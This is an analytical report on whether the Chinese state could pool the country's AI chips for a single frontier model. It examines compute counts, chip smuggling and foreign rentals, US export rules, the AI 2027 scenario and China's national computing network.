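# Could the Chinese state pool the country's computing power for one frontier AI project?

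## What would it mean to pool a country's compute for one AI project?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and by extension the chips that supply it. China has a lot of compute, but no single organisation owns it all. Technology companies, state telecom carriers, local governments and research institutes have all bought AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models) for their own purposes, and their data centres are spread across the country. Since about 2025, some American analysts have expected the Chinese government to pool these chips for one leading AI model. That would be a way to make up for US export controls, which keep the best American-designed chips out of China. Whether Beijing could do this, and whether it would want to, depends first on what "pool" means.

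The big private owners of compute are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which Dean (2025) groups together in *Compute Forecast*. The state carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run large data centres and rent out capacity. Local governments have built data centres equipped with AI accelerators, which Chinese officials call intelligent computing centres, and are still building more. Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory*, reported in July that the city of Beijing planned to add some. State institutes such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen keep clusters for research. Dean notes that Chinese companies probably also use many chips in Malaysia and Singapore. The Chinese government could not simply requisition those chips.

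### What a frontier training run needs

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the continuous computation that sets them. The chips read a batch of text, compute the model's predictions, compare these with the real text, and work out whether raising or lowering each parameter would shrink the error. This list of corrections is called the gradient. The chips apply it, then repeat the process with the next batch. This can go on for months in a frontier run, in which the developer hopes to match or beat the best models in the world.

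Engineers measure computing work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and a chip's speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). Dean estimates that OpenAI's largest run of 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for four months. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them running constantly at full speed could do roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. Dean's estimate is lower because it assumes that only about 30% of this capacity goes to useful work. A single H100 would have needed more than 30,000 years to complete the same run.

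Memory is the other reason for using many chips. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient, and running statistics used to steady the updates to the parameter. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 200 of them to hold one copy, regardless of training speed.

Developers divide the work in three ways, usually all at once. In data parallelism, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. At the end of every step, the groups average their gradients so that all copies stay identical. The gradient for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes, and a step may last only seconds.

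Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer, one of the stages through which a model passes its input. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes part of the result, and the chips must combine their parts before the next layer can start. They do this in every layer of every step, so developers keep them in the same server or rack. Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The chips exchange much less data because they send only the results at the boundaries between groups, but each chip sits idle until work reaches it.

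The research group Epoch AI points out that with tens of thousands of chips, communication grows and the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Because every copy of the model must finish its step before the results are averaged, the slowest chip or network connection holds up the rest. This causes little trouble for a company that fills one building with identical chips, but a government that borrows several makes of chip from owners in several provinces would face such delays throughout the system.

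### One unit for many chips

Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure a chip's rated arithmetic speed relative to one H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the company's strongest chip of 2026, does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (one petaflop) on 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of an H100. So 10,000 of these chips equal about 5,000 H100e.

Compute totals can mislead in two ways. First, chips work faster on less precise numbers. By Epoch AI's figures, the Ascend 950 does one petaflop at 8 bits and two at 4 bits, so a thousand of them amount to one or two exaflops (EFLOPS, a billion billion operations per second) depending on the precision. A total in EFLOPS therefore needs a stated precision. Second, H100e leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further behind Nvidia's in practice than on paper because their software is less mature.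 A national total in H100e is best read as an upper limit, since it adds up chips that may never be able to work together.

### Four degrees of pooling

"Centralising compute" can mean anything from recording it in a spreadsheet to nationalising the industry, and much of the confusion about China comes from conflating the two. It helps to distinguish four degrees of centralisation.

The mildest form of pooling is a *register*, in which the state records who owns which chips, where they are and how busy they are. This doesn't change what the chips are used for, but a government would need the information for any more ambitious form of pooling.

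Under *central scheduling*, a state platform sends separate jobs to whichever data centre has room. A university's job might run in a half-empty centre two provinces away. Each job still runs inside one centre, so chips with different owners never have to exchange gradients. The national computing network is meant to work roughly this way. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a decades-long plan to make AI computing as easy to draw on as electric light.

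A *shared run* is one training run that uses many owners' chips at the same time. It combines all the difficulties of the training loop: different types of chips, long distances, several operators and the need to keep everything synchronized. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that companies might spread a run over several sites when one site cannot get enough power. A company that does this can choose its own chips, lay its own cables and direct its own staff, but ByteDance, China Mobile and a provincial government sharing a run would start without most of these advantages.

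A *merged project* goes furthest, with the state taking over the researchers, data and code as well as the chips, including those used for experiments and for inference (running a finished model to answer users). The training run is only part of what a leading lab does. Dean's best guess is that OpenAI's compute in 2024 went 40% to training runs, 20% to generating artificial training data, 4% to research experiments and about a third to serving customers. Even if this breakdown is well off, a pool that supplied chips only for the training run would leave the project short of compute for the work before and after it.

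### The argument that Beijing will centralise

Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the reasoning for such a move in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written by early 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Harithas argues that the US government restricts chip exports because it cares about advanced AI, so the controls' success should be measured in compute. The United States was far ahead on that measure, and he projected that it would have about three times as many accelerators as China at the end of 2025.

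Harithas then argues that "national compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." A lab can train a model only with the chips it can reach, so what matters is whether China can bring enough of them together for at least one lab to match the Americans. He compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a state needs enough weapons but not as many as its rival. He thought that China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips at xAI's site in Memphis, and could possibly keep up as American labs moved to 300,000 or 500,000.

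Harithas then deduces from what a Chinese planner ought to want that Beijing will likely build clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that one lab can come close to parity. He points to the national computing network and to the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body created in 2023 under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also leads the party's group on semiconductors. Both suggest that the state wants to coordinate, but neither shows a decision to put the country's chips behind one lab, and Harithas cites no such decision.

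The distinction between total and concentrated compute seems right, because ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips are much worse for one training run than a single cluster of 100,000. Harithas's arithmetic is shakier. He compares clusters by number of chips, although most of the Chinese chips he counts are Huawei Ascends or export versions of Nvidia chips. Even 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, which are newer than any chip he considered, would equal only about 50,000 H100e. He also compares 8,840 exaflops in American labs with a target of 300 for the Chinese network, but he counts each H100 as four petaflops, whereas Dean counts it as one. The thirtyfold gap holds only if the Chinese target assumes the same low precision as his four-petaflop figure.

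For one lab to use China's chips, whoever has them now would also have to give them up, and someone would have to make them work together. Harithas sees a different limit. He expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and thinks a "scrappy patchwork" will no longer work at that scale. On his account, pooling would give China some extra years but would not settle the contest.

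### The "AI 2027" scenario

The most detailed picture of a merger comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published as a forecast in April 2025. It describes, month by month, a race to superhuman AI between two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written an earlier scenario that held up well.

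AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, equivalent to about 3 million H100 chips, and its best lab is six months behind. The General Secretary, who had been suspicious of software companies, commits to a national push. The labs begin by sharing ideas, and over the following year their best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. China builds a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. At this stage, the collective already uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to the zone.

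The share inside the zone is smaller and grows more slowly. It reaches 40% of Chinese compute in February 2027, about 2 million H100e, and a chart in the web version of *AI 2027* shows it at 70% by that December. Even then, OpenBrain alone has twice as much compute as DeepCent. (The summary of *AI 2027* gives the zone 10% of world compute in 2026, which does not fit, because 40% of China's 12% share is about 5%.)

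In footnotes, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why the collective gets only half of the country's compute at first. The rest is running the economy, especially internet companies' recommendation systems, and much of it sits in small clusters far apart. Within the merged project, one campus trains the new model, another produces artificial data, and a third runs experiments, so no training run spans all the members' chips. The project also relies more on new chips at a new site than on existing chips left in place. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that mixed chips would strain the network and make the training code slow and prone to failure. In the story, a stolen American AI model helps fix most of these problems within about a month, which seems optimistic.

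*AI 2027*'s starting figure for China, 12% of world AI compute measured in H100e, now looks too high. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that builds on Dean's, puts China at only about 5% in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts. It gives a reason why estimates differ so much, which is that Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work.

Mid-2026 has passed with no public sign of the merger. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three more big companies from other parts of the tech industry have started to build their own models. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes Beijing's approach as "managed pluralism". When the developer MiniMax released its M4 model in early December 2026, its founder gave the model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to *China's AI shifts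 to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). A lab inside a national pool might also complain of a compute shortage, but MiniMax was plainly still a company with its own product and shortage.

The scenario as a whole is running behind schedule. AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in March 2027. Their median dates for roughly that point now range from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). In 2025 they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were already somewhat later.

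Stretching the story's timeline at the August rate puts its mid-2026 chapter between September 2026 and January 2027, so the merger is not yet very late. But this calculation assumes that politics in Beijing moves at the same pace as software progress. In the story, the merger happens because party leaders are alarmed by the American lead and overrule their own earlier preferences, and measures of coding speed can't predict when they would do that.

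## How many AI chips does China have, and who holds them?

According to the most detailed public count, Chinese organisations had access to computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) in early 2026, more than a third of it rented in other countries.

### Counting the chips

Aqib Zakaria made this count in spring 2026 for *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. He counted the chips from each source and converted them to H100e using their rated speed on 8-bit numbers.

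| Source | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 1.97 million | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 0.38 million | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | – | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | – | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

US export rules determined which chips Chinese companies could legally buy. Until October 2022 they could buy Nvidia's A100, and they bought perhaps 198,000. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips, to comply with the new limits. It sold about 120,000 of each in China before the US restricted those too, a year later. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, so the H20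 makes up three quarters of the legally bought chips but less than half of their compute. Measuring in H100e somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, because it has fast memory. Zakaria thinks it may outperform the H100 at inference.

Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100e, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was second with 70,500 H100e from 470,000 weaker chips. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each supplied between 25,000 and 45,000 H100e, and five smaller makers supplied about 37,000 in total.

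Chips "made by Chinese companies" can contain silicon made abroad. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of US export rules. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so all the Ascends in Zakaria's count would need about 1.9 million dies, which TSMC's supply could have covered. In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Nick Corvino wrote in spring 2026 that much of Huawei's production still depended on this stockpile. The chips are in China either way, but their number is a poor guide to how many more Huawei can make.

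Zakaria's count could be too high or too low. It does not subtract chips that have burned out. But the market research firm IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 alone, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is hard to reconcile with 1.5 million H20s over the chip's whole sales life. IDC may include weaker Nvidia cards that Zakaria ignores, which would add many chips but not much compute. If it doesn't, his figure for legal purchases is too low.

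### How many chips were smuggled?

Zakaria's smuggling estimate starts from a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025 he added 312,000 H100e, based on a simulation that draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input. The news that US prosecutors had charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia hardware led him to raise his 2025 median from 240,000 to that figure.

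Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists allege went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, about 282,000 H100e in total. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this. The Supermicro case involves servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounted the total for allegations that may be false, then scaled it up by assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gave 530,000 H100e.

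The second method is based on the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips a dealer sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000. The agreement between the methods is only somewhat reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap anyway.

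Epoch AI's and Zakaria's estimates differ less in the number of chips (466,000 against 378,000) than in the type. Epoch AI assumes that more of them were B200s and other chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Trade records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling along one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Using Epoch AI's median instead of Zakaria's raises the stock inside China from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e, and the total to just over 3 million.

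### Counting the work instead

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino instead estimated how many chips China would need for the work its AI systems do. Inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses would require about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He assumed that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000. Training adds 128,000, which he extrapolated from the computing time that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. China would therefore need at least 558,000 H100e in total.

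Corvino estimated the whole stock by assuming that only 20% of the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, while the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. Dividing the 558,000 chips at work by 0.2 gives a total of about 2.8 million. Zakaria and Corvino compared their numbers only after both had finished, and were surprised by how close the estimates were.

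I would not be much reassured by the match, if the first person had a place here; put plainly, it is weak evidence.

Corvino's result would be 1.9 million if the assumed 20% were 30%, and 5.6 million if it were 10%. He also seems to count idle time twice, because his 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training clusters that are idle for eight months of the year. If 20% is the share of chips in use at a given moment, he should divide only the number in use by 0.2. By his figures, about 271,000 H100e are in use (237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training), which gives a total stock of about 1.4 million. Corvino's 20% also refers to chips that China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented.

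### Why China's share of world compute runs from 5% to 15%

Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of this, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Google alone had about 5 million H100e. But the 5% covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought openly. Zakaria's figures for the same chips add up to about 1.16 million H100e, or 6% of the world total, so the two estimates roughly agree.

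Including smuggled chips (using Epoch AI's median estimate) and chips from the smaller Chinese makers raises the share to about 10%. Adding rented chips raises it to about 15%.

Published figures also differ by date and method. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. This estimate counts chips by location, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 15% that *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) attributes to Epoch AI is an older estimate, and China's share has fallen since. Zakaria's total is 14% of the world's compute only because he includes rented chips, so its closeness to the older 15% is a coincidence. The 10% estimate is the most relevant of these figures for a pool on Chinese soil.

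### Chips, exaflops and the official total

Harithas forecast for CSIS that China would have 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025, made up of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Ascends. This total counts physical chips rather than H100e, and it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. At Zakaria's conversion rates, the chips would equal 1.2 to 2.5 million H100e, depending on the mix of models. Zakaria's own estimates add up to about 4.8 million chips inside China, averaging 38% of an H100's speed.

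In ChinaTalk, Corvino illustrates why that average matters by comparing two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100e. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best available, in a handful of large data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, most of them weak and many scattered. He argues that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models, because weaker chips have to exchange data more often. China's average chip is much closer to the second country's.

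Harithas reports an official target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025 but doesn't specify the numerical precision, so the target could equal about 300,000 H100 equivalents (at 16 bits) or only 150,000 (at 8 bits). The target is for the national computing network, which may not include every chip in the country. Officials reported 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, so either China had far exceeded the target or the two figures measure different things.

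A newer official figure allows a better check on Zakaria's count. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year. Xinhua, the state news agency, did not state the precision. But Tao gives the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025 as a 16-bit figure, and 788 × 2.77 is 2,183, so the new total probably uses 16 bits as well. An H100's 16-bit speed is about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half the 8-bit rating in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the conversion is:

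2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

If the official total used 8 bits, it would be only 1.1 million, well below what Zakaria found.

The 16-bit figure is about 400,000 H100e higher than Zakaria's count of 1.8 million for chips inside China, partly because his data mostly stop at the end of 2025. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's count cited an official speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100e at 16 bits. That is slightly below Zakaria's count, which makes sense if officials count working capacity, because chips can take months to go from sale to operation.

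The later rise from 1,590 to 2,185 EFLOPS is harder to explain, because it means another 600,000 H100e in six months. Corvino expected Huawei to make 300,000 to 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in all of 2026, which is 460,000 H100e at most. Chips bought in 2025 but switched on later could make up the difference, as could more smuggling than Zakaria assumed. Some data centres may also have reported their speed at 8 bits, or reported capacity that was not yet running. About 2 million H100e seems a reasonable working figure for the chips inside China in mid-2026, give or take several hundred thousand.

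### Who holds the chips

Who owns China's AI chips is much less certain than how many there are in total. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers into one category and has left the breakdown for later work. Most of the evidence on individual companies comes from reports of orders and spending.

The legally bought Nvidia chips seem to be concentrated in a few private companies. CSIS names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as confirmed buyers of the A800 and H800. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* describes orders from three Chinese firms for over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. Some of these chips may never have been delivered, but the orders are large compared with the 1.5 million H20s that Zakaria counts for the whole country.

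ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. How much compute this bought depends on the chip model. At the price in the three firms' orders, about $12,000 per chip, it would pay for nearly a million H20s, or 145,000 H100e. At the price of the newer servers in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, it would pay for 670,000 H100e. ByteDance's purchases that year could therefore equal 8% to 37% of the compute inside China.

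Alibaba and Baidu also design chips, though Huawei supplies far more than either. Zakaria counts these chips by maker, so his figures do not show how many stay in the makers' own data centres. Huawei runs some large sites itself. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

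It is easier to infer what kind of chips the state carriers and local governments hold than how many. Tao reports that more than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres in late 2025, led by technology firms and state-owned enterprises. New guidelines required data centres with government support to use only domestic chips, and unfinished projects had to replace foreign ones. So the chips that Beijing controls most directly are probably mostly Ascends. Many also ended up in scattered, low-quality data centres after local governments and inexperienced companies rushed to buy chips, according to ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained*.

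In Zakaria's count, Huawei chips provide less than 40% of the compute inside China. Even if state bodies held all of those chips, a large pool would probably need private companies' chips too.

Sales of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, could further increase private firms' share of China's computing power. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, and Zakaria's count excludes these. In May the US government approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reported that the deals were still waiting for clearance in Beijing. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) cites a reported cap of 75,000 chips per customer. If all ten firms bought the maximum, they would add 750,000 H100e, more than all of Huawei's chips in Zakaria's count.

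### Chips that Beijing could not pool

Smuggled chips would be hard to use in a pool. Nvidia does not service them, so a large cluster might be difficult to keep running. The chips' owners have little to fear from Beijing, since selling such chips is legal in China, but they might not want a state register to record hardware that US investigators are looking for.

The rented chips are a bigger problem because they belong to foreign companies and are subject to foreign law. Zakaria's estimate of about a million H100e depends most on a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. King gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and the upper limit is all the compute that cloud companies could rent out after American AI labs have taken their share. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

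The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That seems wrong for a run done entirely at one foreign site, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Beijing could in principle ask a company to train a model there and bring the finished parameters home. But it could not move the chips, and the company renting them out or a foreign government could end the arrangement.

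Renting was legal because of a gap in US export controls. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency in charge of those controls, restated that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to obtain advanced American chips anywhere in the world. But in 2009 the bureau had concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

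On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Tencent's deal in Japan is almost fifty times as large. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several linked data centres,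 because the rule adds their capacity together.

The rule also requires a licence for nearly all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. It exempts commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could keep some foreign capacity for its video feeds but not for training language models. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. The bureau will decide applications case by case, so Chinese companies may keep some of the roughly one million H100e they rent.

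## Could the state's computing network put idle data centres to work on one model?

If Chinese companies lose some of the chips they rent abroad, unused chips at home will matter more. China seems to have plenty, since Chinese industry sources put average use of the country's AI data centres at 30% to 37%. The government is building a national network to find spare capacity and send work to it. But much of that capacity would be of little use for training a frontier model, and the planners do not intend the network to combine many data centres into one machine.

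### From "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to a national network

The network began as "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme that Beijing launched in February 2022 to move computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and renewable power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) groups it with earlier state projects that carry water, electricity and gas across the country. Planners named eight regions as hubs and chose ten sites within them for large clusters of data centres. By mid-2024, direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The largest investors included the state telecom carriers, Huawei and ByteDance's Chinese arm, Douyin.

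AI was a minor part of the programme at first. The government's 2023 action plan set a target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025, of which only 35% was to be AI computing, according to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hanso adds that the target was for 32-bit calculations, which AI chips perform much more slowly than 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Harithas's comparison of the target with American labs' compute was therefore not like for like.

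In April 2026 China's leaders made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics. It now consists of the eight hubs, the ten clusters and three zones where planners coordinate data centres with power supply. Xinhua counts more than 70 data links between the hubs and the main regions they serve. That autumn the central authorities called for the network again in economic guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

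### What the platform does

Customers reach the network through the China Computing Platform, which the industry ministry oversees. According to Zhou (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, the platform was set up to address scattered data centres, the lack of a reliable inventory, slow monitoring and poor coordination between regions. Provincial platforms in all 31 regions of mainland China now send it data on computing capacity and how much of it is in use.

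The platform is also a marketplace. More than 200 suppliers offer about 2,000 computing products there, and over 10,000 companies have registered as users. Customers can rent chips or pay to use any of about 300 AI models already running on someone else's chips.

Routing, in which the platform chooses where a job runs, is the least developed part. In July 2025, Reuters described plans for a state-run cloud that would sell surplus computing power from many owners (Malay Mail, 2025). Chen Yili, an engineer at the industry ministry's think tank, said customers would only have to specify how much computing and network capacity they needed, not which chips. Chen's slides listed 2028 as the target for standard connections between public computing centres.

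This is a reasonable ambition for inference, because a supplier can install a finished model on its own chips in advance and customers need only see the answers. But a company that wants to train a model has its own code, usually written for one make of chip, so the underlying hardware matters a great deal. There are commercial gaps too. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) reported in November that owners still had no trusted way to measure the work they sent each other and settle payment for it.

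Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, set out a three-stage timetable for the network in July 2026, China Daily reported. The first stage, which Gao said was about 70% complete, enters the country's computing resources in one database and updates it in real time. In the second, over the following five years, the network would begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first inside companies or between firms that already cooperate. Tasks would move freely between suppliers, without users knowing where the work was done, only in the third stage, which Gao expected to take one or two decades.

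Of the four degrees of pooling, Gao's first stage is a register, the second is central scheduling for a few participants, and the third is central scheduling for everyone. None of the stages is a shared run. Gao did not promise that fifty data centres could work on the same job, even by the end of the timetable.

The register may also be less complete than Gao's figure suggests. In August 2026 the National Data Administration, which coordinates the network, said that its monitoring and dispatch platform covered 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million petaflops of AI compute (59%), according to Securities Times' *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. (The administration gave these figures at 16-bit precision, which supports the conversion of official totals to H100e used earlier.) Gao's figure may differ because it includes other kinds of computing or comes from another database. It is unclear which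 owners are missing, but if they are mainly private technology companies, the register lacks many of the best chips.

Gao's timetable doesn't limit what the state could do in an emergency. A government that knows where the chips are can take over a data centre by issuing an order and sending engineers, without software that routes jobs automatically. The first of the three stages might therefore be the most useful for a merged project.

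### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

The state could also build new data centres. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and Huawei would supply most of the chips. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* adds that Beijing would pay mainly with government debt and wanted the network by 2028 instead of 2030. Tomás's *China’s reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* reports that at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese.

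*China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, points out that officials had announced the $295 billion figure in January 2025, as the total investment they expected new guidelines on data infrastructure to generate. Spread over five years, it comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies planned to spend $760 billion in 2026 alone.

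Trivium is right about the sum, but China would probably run out of chips before it ran out of money. The comparison with American spending matters less than it seems because China cannot buy chips as freely. Even if only half of the $60 billion went on servers, and a Chinese server cost $36,000 per H100e, twice the price in the Supermicro smuggling case, the money would pay for more than 800,000 H100e a year. Corvino forecast that production of Huawei's main chip in 2026 would be at most 460,000 H100e.

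The carriers' role was new in Bloomberg's report. Large sites full of similar Huawei chips, run by companies that take orders from the state, would be much easier to turn over to one project than hundreds of local data centres. But the reported aim is to spread AI through hospitals, transport and city government, and Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Tomás that these customers should be the first to fill the carriers' centres. Yang also said that the carriers used less of their AI data centres' capacity than competitors with Nvidia chips did, because customers found it slow and difficult to move their software.

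### How the idle centres came about

The existing surplus dates mostly from the rush that followed ChatGPT. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone. At least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. Before most of the projects had opened, Chinese trade journalists complained of "blindly advanced" construction and idle servers in a report cited by Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*.

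Local officials had good reasons to build anyway, because their superiors judged them by money invested, racks installed and rated speed in petaflops, as Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) explains. An AI company cares instead about the price of an hour on a chip that works with its software. Dong'e, a rural county in Shandong, planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. Private investors came for subsidies, cheap electricity and state loans, and many assumed that government bodies would be the customers. Reuters found in procurement documents that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

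The new data centres did not attract enough customers. Four of Reuters's sources put utilisation at 20% to 30% in mid-2025. Local Chinese publications gave the highest estimate of unused new capacity, at up to 80%. MIT Technology Review repeated that figure in an investigation, which TechRadar summarised in *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Operators in Zhengzhou gave away vouchers for free computing time, and some developers elsewhere sold their chips.

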